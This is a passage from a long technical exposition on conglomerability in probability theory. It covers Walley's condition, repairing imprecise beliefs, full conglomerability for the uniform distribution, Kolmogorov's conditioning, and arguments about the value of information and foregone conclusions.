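In the first round, a member survives exactly when its q lies within the range of p. For example, one member has p = 0.51 and q = 0.735. After any size, the upper probability of "positive" is 0.69, so you would sell a one-euro ticket on it for 70 cents. If you sell the ticket only when the size is above 10, nearly all of the deal's value depends on the rival, because lottery E produces such a size less than once in a thousand draws. Under this member, the deal's expected value is about 1/2 × (0.70 − 0.735), a loss of 1.75 cents, so the first round removes the member.

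After the first round, the members have p between 0.54 and 0.66. But the upper probability after the test is now 0.66, and the member with p = 0.54 has q = 0.69. You would sell the same ticket for 67 cents, and your expected loss under this member would be about a cent. So the belief produced by Walley's method still fails his condition.

| Rounds completed | Range of p | Range of q |
|---|---|---|
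| 0 | 0.510–0.690 | 0.465–0.735 |
| 1 | 0.540–0.660 | 0.510–0.690 |
| 2 | 0.560–0.640 | 0.540–0.660 |
| 3 | 0.573–0.627 | 0.560–0.640 |
| 4 | 0.582–0.618 | 0.573–0.627 |

Each round shortens the range of p by a third, so the procedure never ends. After ten rounds p is between 0.598 and 0.602. The ranges converge to p = 0.6, so the extension, which is the most cautious repair of this imprecise belief, is a single precise probability that is conglomerable.

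The limit of the rounds may not always be the extension, since limits of conglomerable beliefs can fail to be conglomerable. One might have to start a new sequence of rounds from the limit, and then perhaps another. Miranda and Zaffalon left this open, but they proved that the limit is the extension in some common cases. If the credal set consists of two probabilities and their mixtures, the limit is the extension whenever the extension exists. For a larger finite number of probabilities and their mixtures, it is enough that each cell's upper probability is at most some fixed multiple of its lower probability. *On the problem of computing the conglomerable natural extension* followed as a journal article in 2014, but in their 2017 review Berti and colleagues still report only sufficient conditions for the procedure to work.

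### Beliefs that cannot be repaired

A single probability that fails conglomerability has no conglomerable natural extension, because removing it leaves nothing. The coin that selects E with a probability w between 0.4 and 0.6 has none either, because only w = 1 would be kept, and that is outside the range.

A belief can also pass the first round and still be impossible to repair. We can describe another example from Miranda and Zaffalon as a disagreement between two advisers. The test again reveals the size of a number but not its sign.

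| | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the size comes from lottery E | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of "positive" in that case | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sizes that the rival can draw | Even only | Even or odd, equally likely |
| Probability of "positive" if the rival draws | 3/4 | 0 |

After any size, the advisers and their mixtures assign "positive" a probability between 1/2 and 1, so you would buy a ticket on "positive" for 49 cents. If you buy only when the size is odd and very large, the second adviser expects you to lose about 18 cents, because that adviser gives probability 3/8 to an odd size from the rival, whose sign is always negative. Under a mixture of the two advisers, the expected loss is proportional to the second adviser's share, if the sizes are large enough. The first adviser expects no loss, because that adviser's rival draws only even sizes.

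Only the first adviser remains after this round. But this adviser now gives "positive" a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.625, which would drop to exactly 0.5 whatever the size turned out to be. A second round therefore removes this adviser too, so no extension exists.

Berti and colleagues report several necessary conditions for the extension to exist and several sufficient ones, but none that is both. Williams's theory does not have this difficulty. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2017) proves that, for any prices coherent in his sense, there is a smallest coherent set of desirable gambles that reproduces them exactly. The construction uses only finite sums, so it takes only one step.

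Within a conglomerable theory, it can be safer to build the belief in the order of the tests than to repair it later. One starts with a belief about the results of the first test alone, then adds, for each result, a belief about the results of the next test, and so on, ending with a belief about everything else. For one test, the combined price is L(f) = L(f*), so today's price for f equals today's price for f*, its price tomorrow. For several tests, one applies this rule repeatedly, working back from the last. The result, called the marginal extension, generalises the law of total expectation. Miranda and colleagues prove that for nested partitions it is the conglomerable natural extension of the beliefs used to build it.

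This method cannot express everything that someone might believe before the tests. In the 2011 example that needed two rounds, the lower probability of "negative" is 3/8 before the test, and in the repaired belief it is 1/3 after every result. A marginal extension built from those later beliefs would give "negative" a lower probability of only 1/3 before the test.

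## A number drawn uniformly from an interval: requiring the property in every partition

The repairs so far deal with one test or a short list of tests. Walley wanted a belief to satisfy his condition in every partition, whether or not anyone plans to run the test, which theorists call full conglomerability. A number drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1 shows how much this requirement depends on how results with probability zero are treated.

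Under the uniform distribution, the probability that the number lies in some part of the interval is the length of that part. The total length of an infinite sequence of separate pieces is the sum of their lengths, so the distribution is countably additive. Each single point has length zero, yet all the points together have length 1. Countable additivity allows this because the points are uncountable, meaning that no list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on includes them all. Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2023) discuss a stronger rule, complete additivity, in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*. This rule would exclude the uniform distribution because it requires any union of events with probability zero to have probability zero, however many events there are.

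### When the results have positive probability

In *Envelopes of conditional probabilities extending a strategy and a prior probability*, Petturiti and Vantaggi (2016) consider a test that reveals which of the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/8 to 1/4 and so on contains the number. The intervals have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Pruss (2012) gives a short argument that if an event A would have probability at least c after every result, its probability before the test is also at least c. By countable additivity, P(A) is the sum of P(A | B) × P(B) over all the intervals B. Each P(A | B) is at least c and the P(B) add up to 1, so P(A) is at least c.

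A test that reveals the exact number has uncountably many results, each with probability zero. Walley's condition ignores such cells. On the countably many that can remain in any partition, countable additivity guarantees that a gamble pieced together from acceptable pieces is acceptable. The uniform distribution therefore passes in every partition whose cells have a length. (Some subsets of the interval have no length, which matters for credal sets below.)

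Walley proved that, for a single probability defined on every subset of the space, countable additivity implies full conglomerability in his sense. He also proved the converse for probabilities that take infinitely many different values. Without that condition, the converse can fail. For example, one version of the rival lottery gives every set of whole numbers a probability of either 0 or 1, and every finite set 0, so it is finitely but not countably additive. No partition can have two cells with positive probability, since each would have probability 1. Conglomerability therefore never involves an infinite sum, and this lottery satisfies it in every partition.

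This way of avoiding the problem fails if a probability takes infinitely many values. Berti and colleagues point out that the gaps described in the 1984 theorem then occur even in partitions whose cells all have positive probability, and Walley's condition applies to those partitions.

### When the results have probability zero

In de Finetti and Dubins's theory, someone can have a probability for A given B for every possible event B, including events of probability zero, because they did not define conditional probability as a ratio. These probabilities must satisfy two main rules. Given B, they must be finitely additive and give B probability 1. The probability of "A and C" given B must also equal the probability of A given B times the probability of C given "A and B".

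A number is drawn uniformly from [0, 1), and A is the event that it is below 0.9. A hypothetical test sorts the numbers in [0, 1) into triples. Each x below 0.9 is grouped with 0.9 + x/18 and 0.95 + x/18. For example, the triple for x = 0.36 is {0.36, 0.92, 0.97}. As x runs from 0 up to 0.9, the second number runs from 0.9 up to 0.95 and the third from 0.95 up to 1, so every number belongs to exactly one triple.

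If we treat the three numbers in a triple as equally likely, A has probability 1/3 after every result but 0.9 now, so conglomerability fails even though the present belief is countably additive. The theory of de Finetti and Dubins permits this treatment, which seems natural because the distribution is uniform.

The rules permit much stranger beliefs. Suppose you would give some unrelated event, such as a lamp being on, a probability of 0.99 whichever exact number you learned. A formula of Petturiti and Vantaggi shows that your present probability for the lamp could still be anything from 0 to 1, unless you also require conglomerability, which forces it to be 0.99.

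You could repair the triples by giving x a conditional probability of 0.9 and each of the other two numbers 0.05, but the same kind of repair cannot work for every test at once. You can see this from tests that pair each number x in the left half of the interval with a number y in the right half.

1. In the first family of tests, you slide the left half onto the right half and then shift it along by some fixed amount, with numbers that pass the right-hand end re-entering at 1/2. There is one test for each amount of shift. Any set of x's is as long as the set of y's paired with it. Conglomerability for gambles therefore requires x and y to have probability 1/2 each, given the pair, with exceptions of total probability zero in each test.
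2. In the second family, before shifting, you stretch the first third of the left half to double its length and squeeze the rest to half its length. For x below 1/6, a short interval of x's is now paired with an interval of y's twice as long. Conglomerability therefore requires x to have probability 1/3, again with exceptions of total probability zero.
3. Every pair belongs to exactly one test in each family. In the theory of de Finetti and Dubins, the probability of x given {x, y} is a single number, whichever test revealed the pair. It cannot be both 1/2 and 1/3.

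Even with the permitted exceptions, some test in one of the families must fail if the conditional probabilities vary regularly enough with x and y to be averaged. Almost every pair would need the value 1/2, but almost every pair with x below 1/6 would also need 1/3.

For an uncountable size of infinity κ, a probability is κ-additive if, for every growing collection of at most κ events, the probability of their union is the limit of their probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2017) proved in *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* that if a probability is not κ-additive, its conditional probabilities fail to be conglomerable in some partition with at most κ cells.

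The uniform distribution violates this kind of additivity. This is easiest to see under the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the interval. One can then order the points so that each has only countably many predecessors. Each set of predecessors has probability zero, but the sets grow along the order, and together they cover the whole interval, which has probability 1.

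The theorem uses the theory of de Finetti and Dubins. It also assumes that enough sets have probabilities for the proof to construct the partition it needs, and that κ is not weakly inaccessible. A weakly inaccessible infinity is so large that one cannot reach it from smaller ones in the usual ways, and one cannot prove from the standard axioms of set theory that any exist. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) still cites the result in this form.

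### Why the two theorems are compatible

Countable additivity is enough for full conglomerability under Walley's theorem but not under the 2017 theorem, because only the 2017 theorem counts cells of probability zero. The triples resemble de Finetti's fair draw from the whole numbers in that the present belief passes Walley's condition, although his theory rejects combining that belief with a probability of 1/3 in every cell.

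Full conglomerability requires only that, for each partition taken separately, some later beliefs fit the present one. The later belief about a pair can therefore be imprecise, and it can depend on which test revealed the pair. Imprecision is sometimes unavoidable. Berti and colleagues cite an example of Walley's in which a single probability meets this requirement for a partition, but only with imprecise later beliefs.

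### Kolmogorov's alternative

Most probability textbooks follow a third approach, from Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 book. Kolmogorov conditioned on a whole collection of events whose truth the test would settle, rather than on one event at a time. He defined the conditional probability of A as a function of the test result whose integral over any set S of results in the collection, weighted by the present probabilities, equals P(A and S). This builds the law of total probability into the definition.

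In the triples test, the rule determines the conditional probabilities for almost every result. A short interval of x's with length h belongs to the same cells as two other intervals, each of length h/18. The first interval makes up h/(h + h/9) = 0.9 of the total length, which is also the present probability of A. Conglomerability therefore holds, apart from exceptions of total probability zero.

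*Improper Regular Conditional Distributions* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2001) describes three drawbacks of this approach. The best known is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, in which the same information can lead to different beliefs depending on which test supplied it. For instance, the pair {0.1, 0.6} belongs to one test in each of the two families above. The natural version of Kolmogorov's rule gives 0.1 a probability of 1/2 if the pair came from the unstretched test and 1/3 if it came from the stretched one. Other amounts of stretching can give any value strictly between 0 and 1.

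Kolmogorov replied that, for any two tests, such conflicts have total probability zero. That holds here because an unstretched test and a stretched one share only a few isolated pairs. But Seidenfeld and colleagues warn that the conflicts can become universal when there are enough tests. The two families illustrate this, since every pair with x below 1/6 has conflicting values. In a 1999 passage that Stewart and Nielsen quote, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld objected that a statistician who learns that an event has occurred must be able to work out what to believe given that event. Someone who learns only that the number is 0.1 or 0.6 cannot do this under Kolmogorov's approach.

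The second drawback is that the conditional probabilities of separate events may not together form a probability distribution. In the standard example, the test reveals the exact number, and the uniform distribution is extended to one additional set E whose length is undefined.

1. If a conditional distribution exists, then for almost every x it must give x probability 1 after the test reveals x.
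2. The probability of E after the test must therefore be 1 if x is in E and 0 if it is not.
3. But Kolmogorov's definition requires this probability to be a measurable function of x, meaning roughly one regular enough for integration. The set where it equals 1 would then have a length, and so would E.

No conditional distribution can therefore exist, even though it is obvious what someone should believe about E once they know the number.

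In other cases a conditional distribution exists but is improper, meaning that it can give probability less than 1 to an event that the test has shown to be true. Suppose the collection consists of every countable set of numbers in the interval and every set that leaves out only countably many. It includes each single point, so knowing which of its sets contain the number identifies it exactly. Each of these sets has probability 0 or 1, so the averaging rule holds if the conditional distribution after every result is the original uniform distribution. If the number is 0.3, this distribution gives 0.3 probability zero even though the test has identified it. Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that such a distribution cannot represent anyone's coherent degrees of belief.

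A similar difficulty arises for a partition that is easy to describe. If the interval is bent into a circle, it can be rotated by a fixed irrational fraction of a full turn. Two points belong to the same cell if repeating this rotation, forwards or backwards, takes one to the other. There are uncountably many cells, each countably infinite. *Ergodic Decomposition* (2019) proves that no countably additive conditional distributions on these cells average back to the uniform distribution. The rotation changes neither the uniform distribution nor the cells, so it would leave the conditional distribution on almost every cell unchanged. All points in such a cell would then have the same probability, but infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

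Finite additivity solves the problem in this case. If we start at any point of the cell and keep rotating, we can define the conditional probability of an event as the long-run fraction of steps that land in it, using a generalised limit where the fraction does not converge. For almost every cell this fraction equals the event's length, so averaging the conditional probabilities over the cells gives the event's unconditional probability. Within a cell, each point has probability zero, as in the rival lottery. Dubins and Karel Prikry asked whether suitable finitely additive conditional distributions exist for every partition of the interval into Borel sets, the sets one can build from intervals by countable operations. Berti and colleagues still listed the question as open in 2017.

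Most practical tests avoid the second and third drawbacks. If the possibilities are real numbers with their usual events, and countably many yes-or-no questions describe the test, then a conditional distribution exists and is almost surely unique and proper. An instrument that displays a number is such a test, because yes-or-no questions about each digit determine the reading. The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox remains, since the tests with pairs are also of this kind.

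Stewart and Nielsen describe the choice between the two theories as a trade-off. Under the theory of de Finetti and Dubins, you have one conditional belief for each event, but the uniform distribution fails conglomerability in some partition. Under Kolmogorov's theory, conglomerability holds, but the anomalies above arise. *Conditional Probability Is Not Countably Additive* adds a consideration in favor of the first theory, arguing that conditional probability cannot be countably additive if it is primitive, as it is for de Finetti and Dubins. The next section discusses whether it is arbitrary to require conglomerability only in countable partitions.

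### Three classes of credal sets

A credal set can pass Walley's condition in one partition and fail it in another. For example, the credal set of the two advisers who disagreed about the sign of a number passes when the test reveals the number's size. Suppose that the second adviser's thinly spread half lies entirely on the even positive numbers, and that a new test has the cells {1, 12, −1}, {3, 14, −2}, {5, 16, −3} and so on, with the even numbers from 2 to 10 added to the first cell. A deal pays a tenth of a cent on any positive odd number, costs a euro on any even number from 12 up, and pays nothing otherwise.

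The first adviser thinks the odd number in each cell is 2,048 times as likely as the even number 11 places above it, so the deal is favourable in every cell. The second adviser gives each of these positive numbers probability zero and values the deal at zero in every cell. The deal is therefore acceptable in every cell, and every cell has positive lower probability. But overall the second adviser expects to lose 50 cents, so the credal set is not fully conglomerable.

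In *Full conglomerability* (2017), Miranda and Zaffalon study which lower previsions do pass in every partition. Berti and colleagues summarise the results as a chain of three classes, each strictly contained in the next:

1. lower envelopes of countably additive probabilities,
2. lower envelopes of fully conglomerable single probabilities,
3. all fully conglomerable lower previsions.

The lottery that gives every set of whole numbers probability 0 or 1 shows that the first two classes differ. It belongs to the second class because it is fully conglomerable and is its own lower envelope. It doesn't belong to the first, because the only member of its credal set is not countably additive.

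If the continuum hypothesis is true, the uniform distribution separates the second class from the third. In this theory, a lower prevision must assign a price to every gamble, even one that depends on a set without a length. The cautious price L(f) is the supremum of the expected values of measurable gambles that never pay more than f. The corresponding credal set contains every finitely additive probability that is defined on all subsets of the interval and agrees with length. A 1929 theorem of Stefan Banach and Kazimierz Kuratowski implies that, under the continuum hypothesis, none of these probabilities is countably additive. Each takes infinitely many values, so by Walley's theorem none is fully conglomerable.

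Yet L is fully conglomerable. Suppose f is acceptable on each of the cells B1, B2, ..., which may be sets without a length, and zero elsewhere.

1. For each n, choose a measurable gamble gn that never pays more than Bn f and whose expected value is at least −ε/2^n, for some small ε.
2. Add up the gn. Each can be positive only inside its own cell, so their gains never overlap and have a finite total expectation. By step 1, the total expected loss is finite as well.
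3. Countable additivity of length now allows us to add the expected values. The sum of the gn never pays more than f, and its expected value is at least −ε. (If the sum falls below the lowest value of f anywhere, we can raise it to that value.) Hence L(f) ≥ −ε for every positive ε, and so L(f) ≥ 0.

Each member of this credal set fails to be conglomerable in some partition, but their lower envelope is conglomerable in every partition. The example of the two advisers showed the same contrast for a single partition.

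### Testing for full conglomerability

Nobody can check every partition one by one, so theorists have looked for simpler conditions. Berti and colleagues list several, which concern how a lower prevision behaves under limits and infinite sums.

One sufficient condition is continuity for increasing sequences, meaning that if gambles f1, f2, ... increase to a gamble f, then L(fn) increases to L(f). This places L in the first class because, if events grow until they cover every possibility, their lower probabilities must approach 1. Their probabilities under every member must then approach 1 too, so every member is countably additive. Continuity for all convergent sequences of gambles is stronger, so it is also sufficient.

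Countable super-additivity also guarantees full conglomerability. It requires the lower prevision of an infinite sum of gambles to be at least the sum of their lower previsions, which is the step missing when the proof for finite partitions is extended to infinite ones.

Neither continuity nor countable super-additivity is necessary. With a vacuous belief about a whole number, continuity fails because the lower probability of "at most n" is 0 for every n, although the number is certain to be at most some n. The belief still belongs to the first class, because it is the lower envelope of the probabilities that are each certain of one number. Countable super-additivity fails for the lottery with probabilities 0 and 1, where a certain loss of one euro is again a sum of pieces that each have expected value zero.

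According to Berti and colleagues, none of the known sufficient conditions is also necessary. However, Miranda and Zaffalon characterise full conglomerability in *Full Conglomerability, Continuity and Marginal Extension* (2016), using a supremum of marginal extensions, the models that work back from later beliefs to present ones. A characterisation of this kind arises from the requirement that L(f) ≥ L(f*) in every partition. The partition with only one cell gives L(f*) = L(f), so the inequality holds in every partition exactly when L(f) is the largest value of L(f*) over all partitions. This condition is exact, but applying it still requires considering every partition.

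No simple necessary and sufficient condition in terms of continuity or additivity seems to be known yet. The mathematics database MaRDI lists twelve works that cite *Full conglomerability* but displays the titles of only nine, none of which mentions such a condition.

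## An offer to see the result before choosing: should conglomerability be required?

A belief that fails Walley's condition can still be coherent in the sense of de Finetti and Williams. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* describes almost a century of controversy over whether rational people should satisfy the condition anyway. The practical effect of failing it is easiest to see in a decision that you can make either before or after a free test.

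With a single probability and a test with finitely many outcomes, seeing the result for free before choosing never lowers your expected gain. Suppose a pump is sound with probability 0.8. Installing it gains 10,000 dollars if it is sound and loses 20,000 if it is faulty, and leaving it out gains nothing. Without an inspection, installing it has an expected gain of 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 20,000 = 4,000 dollars. If a free inspection reveals the pump's condition, you can install it only when it is sound, and the expected gain rises to 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000 dollars.

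In general, let a be the act that is best now. After a result B, you will choose whatever is best then, which is worth at least P(a | B). Looking is therefore worth at least the average of the P(a | B), weighted by the probabilities of the results. By the law of total probability, this average is P(a), the value of choosing now. Leonard Savage proved this, and the statistician I. J. Good defended it in a 1967 article. Pedersen and Wheeler use the name "Good's principle" for the rule that you should not refuse free information that bears on your choice.

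### Paying not to see the number

The step that uses the law of total probability fails for Dubins's belief, which gives lottery E a probability of 1/2 before the draw and 1 after every number. Suppose you must take either a bet or a fee. The bet pays you one dollar if the coin selected the rival lottery and costs you one dollar if it selected E. The fee costs you 50 cents whatever happens. Someone offers to show you the number before you choose. (Pedersen and Wheeler work through this decision. They print the bet's two payoffs the other way round, but their calculation needs this order.)

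If you choose now, the bet is worth 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1 = 0, which is better than losing 50 cents. Whatever number you see, you will then be certain that the coin selected E. The bet will then be worth −1, so you will pay the fee. You know this in advance, so you would pay up to 50 cents to keep the number hidden.

Every failure of conglomerability leads to an offer like this. Suppose your probability for A is p now and would be at least c after every result, where c is larger than p. Suppose also that a price k lies between them. Selling a one-dollar ticket on A for k is worth k − p to you now, but after any result you would refuse to sell at that price. You would pay up to k − p to make the sale before seeing the result, and this amount approaches the gap c − p as k approaches c. The 1984 theorem on the extent of non-conglomerability limits the gap to w, the weight of the purely finitely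 additive part. If w is 0.01, you would pay at most a cent per one-dollar ticket to sell before seeing the result.

The trouble comes from what you will do after looking. Suppose you could commit in advance to paying the fee if the number is at most 10 and taking the bet otherwise. If the coin selects E, you almost always pay 50 cents. If it selects the rival, the number is certain to exceed 10 and you win a dollar. By your current beliefs, this plan is worth just under 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 0.50 = 0.25 dollars, so the number is useful to you as long as you don't condition on it.

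### The same offer with the start-up and the coin

The start-up example produces a similar offer. E is now the event that the company's fate matches a fair coin toss. The probability of E is 1/2 before the toss and anything from 0.1 to 0.9 after either result. The bet pays one dollar if E is true and costs one dollar if it is false, and the fee is again 50 cents.

Before the toss, the bet has an expected value of 0 under every member of your credal set. After heads, its expected value is 2g − 1 under a member with probability g that the company survives, which ranges from −0.80 to 0.80 across the set. The range after tails is the same. Suppose you follow the worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, and choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest.

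| | Before the test | After any number (lotteries) | Worst value after either side of the coin (start-up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| Fee | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

You would take the bet if you chose now, but pay the fee if you chose after seeing either result, so you would again pay up to 50 cents not to see the result. This happens even though the belief satisfies Walley's condition and every member of the credal set is conglomerable.

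Other decision rules avoid the result. Under E-admissibility, an act is permissible if at least one member of the credal set gives it the highest expected value. After heads, the bet has the higher expected value under members with g above 0.25, and the fee does under those with g below 0.25, so both acts are permissible. Pedersen and Wheeler point out that this rule sometimes permits you to refuse free information but never requires it, because you may use any one member to choose after each result, and looking cannot lower your expected value under that member. They also describe a version that breaks ties by using the least informative of the remaining distributions. If that is the member with g = 0.5, the bet is worth 0 after either result, so you would take it both times and looking would leave you no worse off.

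*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) keeps the worst-case rule and changes the present belief instead. It starts with someone who ranks one act above another only if it is better under every probability in a credal set, and who settles the remaining choices after the test by the worst case. It then makes this person's present preferences as incomplete as possible while keeping their ranking of bets on the test results and all their conditional rankings. In the start-up example, the enlarged credal set pairs any survival probability after heads with any after tails, so E's present probability also ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. You would then pay the fee even before the toss, and seeing the result would not change your choice. But you would have given up the probability of 1/2 that follows from the coin's fairness.

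Seidenfeld responds to the start-up case by rejecting the worst-case rule and keeping the imprecise belief. The standard response to Dubins's case does the opposite, keeping the decision rule and requiring countable additivity. Pedersen and Wheeler ask what justifies the difference. They think free information is valuable only under strong assumptions about your future preferences, beliefs and choices, and they consider it unsettled whether conglomerability is the right standard for probability judgements.

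The cases differ in at least one relevant way, because Dubins's belief is a credal set with a single member. For such a set, the worst-case rule and E-admissibility both reduce to maximising expected value, so switching between them cannot help. You would have to change the belief, stop conditioning on the number or stop maximising expected value.

### Accepting a deal case by case

Walley based his requirement on two principles. Under the updating principle, you will accept a deal after learning B if and only if you accept it now on the condition that it is void unless B occurs. Under the conglomerative principle, you should accept now any deal that you would accept after learning the result, whatever it is.

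The conglomerative principle resembles reasoning by cases. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* connects it with a rule for revising beliefs called "Or". Under this rule, if you would draw the same conclusion on learning A as on learning B, you should also draw it on learning that at least one of them is true.

De Finetti and Williams accepted such reasoning only for finitely many cases. The earlier deal to buy a ticket on E for 90 cents supports this limit, because under Dubins's belief you can accept every finite collection of its parts and still have good reason to refuse the whole. Walley replied that only one of the parts will ever take effect. This removes the worry that infinitely many stakes might add up, but it doesn't show that a deal made of favourable parts must be favourable, which de Finetti denied.

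A betting argument tries to establish it by producing a sure loss. Stewart and Nielsen take the argument from a 1983 paper by Seidenfeld and Schervish. With Dubins's belief, it works as follows:

1. You sell a ticket on E for 50 cents, which is your fair price today.
2. For every number n, you also buy a ticket on E for one dollar, with the purchase called off unless n comes up. This price is fair too, because P(E | n) = 1.
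3. Whatever the number, exactly one purchase goes ahead. The ticket you bought cancels the ticket you sold, and you have lost 50 cents.

The argument needs infinitely many bets. If you make the purchases only for the numbers up to a million, the rival lottery will draw a larger number, and you will keep the 50 cents from your sale. De Finetti held that a person needs to avoid sure loss only from finite sets of bets, and that extending this requirement to countable sets assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

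In the rival lottery, a ticket on any particular number has a fair price of zero. Someone who had to honour all their fair bets at once would give away a ticket on every number and be certain to lose a dollar. Requiring people to avoid sure loss from countably many bets therefore rules out merely finitely additive probabilities without any appeal to conglomerability.

Stewart and Nielsen add that the same reasoning seems to extend to uncountable sets of bets. Someone with a uniform distribution over an interval would give away a ticket on every point, so that distribution would be irrational too, which hardly anyone accepts.

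This objection is weaker against Walley's condition than against the betting argument. The condition counts only cells with positive lower probability, so the uniform distribution satisfies it. When the test reveals the number, the rival lottery also satisfies it, but Dubins's belief does not. De Finetti could still object to the infinite sum, but he could not object that the condition excludes every merely finitely additive probability.

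An advantage of the restriction to finite bets is that anyone with consistent prices for some gambles can extend them consistently to any others, as de Finetti wanted. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* proves this for Williams's theory. Under Walley's theory, there may be no such extension, as in the earlier case of beliefs beyond repair.

### Commitments about tomorrow

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld raised a different worry in their 1996 paper *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*. As Stewart and Nielsen explain it, someone whose belief is not conglomerable can know that an experiment will raise their probability of A from below k to at least k. An experimenter could then convince you that the coin selected E just by running the draw and showing you the number. If you know that every result would convince you, it seems you should be convinced already.

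Stewart and Nielsen point out that the same reasoning applies to bets as well as events. If every result would leave you expecting at least k from a bet, it seems you should expect at least k now. Since conglomerability for all bounded bets is equivalent to disintegrability, anyone who accepts the argument in this form must accept disintegrability.

Someone who holds Dubins's belief can reply that knowing what you will believe tomorrow is a reason to believe it today only if you trust tomorrow's belief. You now think the certainty you will have after seeing the number has an even chance of being mistaken. This reply defends the present belief, but if you don't trust the beliefs that conditioning would give you, it is hard to see why you should plan to condition.

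Zaffalon and Miranda's argument in *Probability and Time* (2013) starts from such plans. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Zaffalon and Miranda consider conglomerability a requirement of rationality when people settle their present conditional beliefs and their future commitments together. In *Nonlinear Desirability Theory*, Miranda and Zaffalon also restrict the requirement, to cases where conditioning is used to compute future beliefs automatically. An example would be a program that reads an instrument and updates its prices by a fixed formula.

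A commitment of this kind weakens the objection about infinitely many bets. If such a program uses Dubins's belief, a trader can buy a ticket on E from it today for 51 cents and sell it back for 99 cents after the draw, so two trades are enough. De Finetti could reply that the program's formula is a list of infinitely many conditional offers. But the trader needs to make only one of the later trades, and the program is certain to lose money.

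Miranda and Zaffalon also show that conglomerability can fail even with a finite test if value is not linear. Their example has four possible situations and a test that reveals whether the true one is among the first two or the last two. Suppose someone will risk a loss in one of the four situations but never in two. They accept a deal that loses a dollar in situation 1 and wins a dollar in situation 2, and another that does the same in situations 3 and 4. They refuse the two deals together because the combination loses in both situations 1 and 3. Yet after either test result, only one of the deals would still be in force, and they would accept it. Additivity normally prevents this in finite partitions, but this person's attitude to risk violates additivity. Miranda and Zaffalon take the example as further evidence that automatic updating calls for conglomerability as a separate axiom.

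Troffaes and Goldstein (2013), in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, reject the assumption that future beliefs are fixed in advance. Your conditional probabilities describe bets that you would accept now and that are called off if the condition fails. The theory does not require you to adopt the same probabilities later. You may learn something that does not fit any partition you could have listed beforehand, and you may think further about evidence you already had.

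They replace conditioning with a principle about preferences: if you are sure that at some future time you will prefer U to W, you should not strictly prefer W to U now. For lower previsions they use a version in which a gamble that you are sure to find acceptable later must be acceptable now. Let L_t(f) be the lower prevision that you will actually hold at time t, however you arrive at it. This version is equivalent to requiring, for every gamble f, that

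L(f) ≥ the lowest possible value of L_t(f).

The formula looks like Walley's condition, but the later prices need not come from conditioning. Walley justifies his condition by combining infinitely many called-off deals, whereas Troffaes and Goldstein apply their principle once, to the whole gamble.

For single probabilities, the principle has a consequence similar to disintegrability. Suppose your penalty will be the squared difference between a forecast and the true value of a quantity X.

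1. Tomorrow you will prefer the forecast M, your expectation of X at that time, to any other forecast you could make then. You are sure of this today.
2. Today you should therefore not strictly prefer the forecast M + b, for any constant b.
3. Adding b changes today's expected penalty by b² − 2b × P(X − M). This is never negative only if P(X − M) = 0, so today's expectation of X must equal today's expectation of M.

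If you have Dubins's belief and are sure to condition on the number, you violate the principle. Let X be 1 if the coin selected E and 0 otherwise. Your forecast of X tomorrow will be 1, which has an expected penalty of 1/2 today. A forecast of 1/2 has a penalty of 1/4 either way, so you prefer it today, although you are sure to prefer the forecast of 1 tomorrow.

However, the principle conflicts with Dubins's belief only if you also have a sure plan to become certain of E. Troffaes and Goldstein prove that the principle leaves your present beliefs about a problem unchanged if, for each possibility, you allow for some future, even one with probability zero, in which you are certain of that possibility. You could satisfy this condition by allowing that someone might show you the coin as well as the number.

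Troffaes and Goldstein also do not regard the principle as a universal law of rationality, because you may expect to forget things, or expect your personality to change in a way that makes your later judgements suspect. They do not adopt the corresponding principle that a gamble sure to be unacceptable later must be unacceptable now. That principle would add nothing for single probabilities, but for lower previsions it would exclude cases that the standard theory allows. They find it much less compelling, since failing to accept a gamble may only mean that you are undecided.

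Their objection limits Zaffalon and Miranda's argument without refuting it. A person who expects to think again after the test can keep a belief that is not conglomerable, but the case for conglomerability is strong for the program that updates by formula.

### Why stop at countable partitions?

If foregone conclusions are irrational, it seems arbitrary to require conglomerability only in countable partitions, since an experiment with uncountably many results could lead to a foregone conclusion just as easily as one with countably many. But under de Finetti and Dubins's theory of conditional probability, requiring conglomerability in all partitions would exclude the uniform distribution, as the previous section showed. Stewart and Nielsen report that opponents of countable additivity conclude that the argument proves too much, and that conglomerability is required only in finite partitions.

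One reply is to adopt Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability and accept its anomalies. Another is to use Walley's condition, which considers only cells with positive lower probability. There can be at most countably many of these, which gives a reason for limiting the requirement to countably many cells. But anyone who thinks a result of probability zero can still be a reason to change one's mind will find that reason too convenient.

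In the 2013 paper *Why Countable Additivity?*, Easwaran proposed a comparative principle that constrains probabilities only on countable partitions, without any such exclusion. It says that no probability Q may give every cell of a partition a higher value than your probability P does, since Q would then have given more probability to whichever cell turned out to be true. The principle can't exclude anything in an uncountable partition, because Q would have to give uncountably many cells positive probability, which is impossible. It therefore allows the uniform distribution but excludes the rival lottery, which gives every number probability zero when lottery E gives every number more.

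The principle is equivalent to the strict form of disintegrability, in which P(A) is the ordinary infinite sum of the P(A and B). Stewart and Nielsen prove this for countable partitions whose cells all have positive probability:

1. Suppose some Q gives every cell more than P does. The values of Q on the cells add up to at most 1, so the values of P add up to less than 1. Disintegrability then fails for the event that some cell or other is true, which has probability 1.
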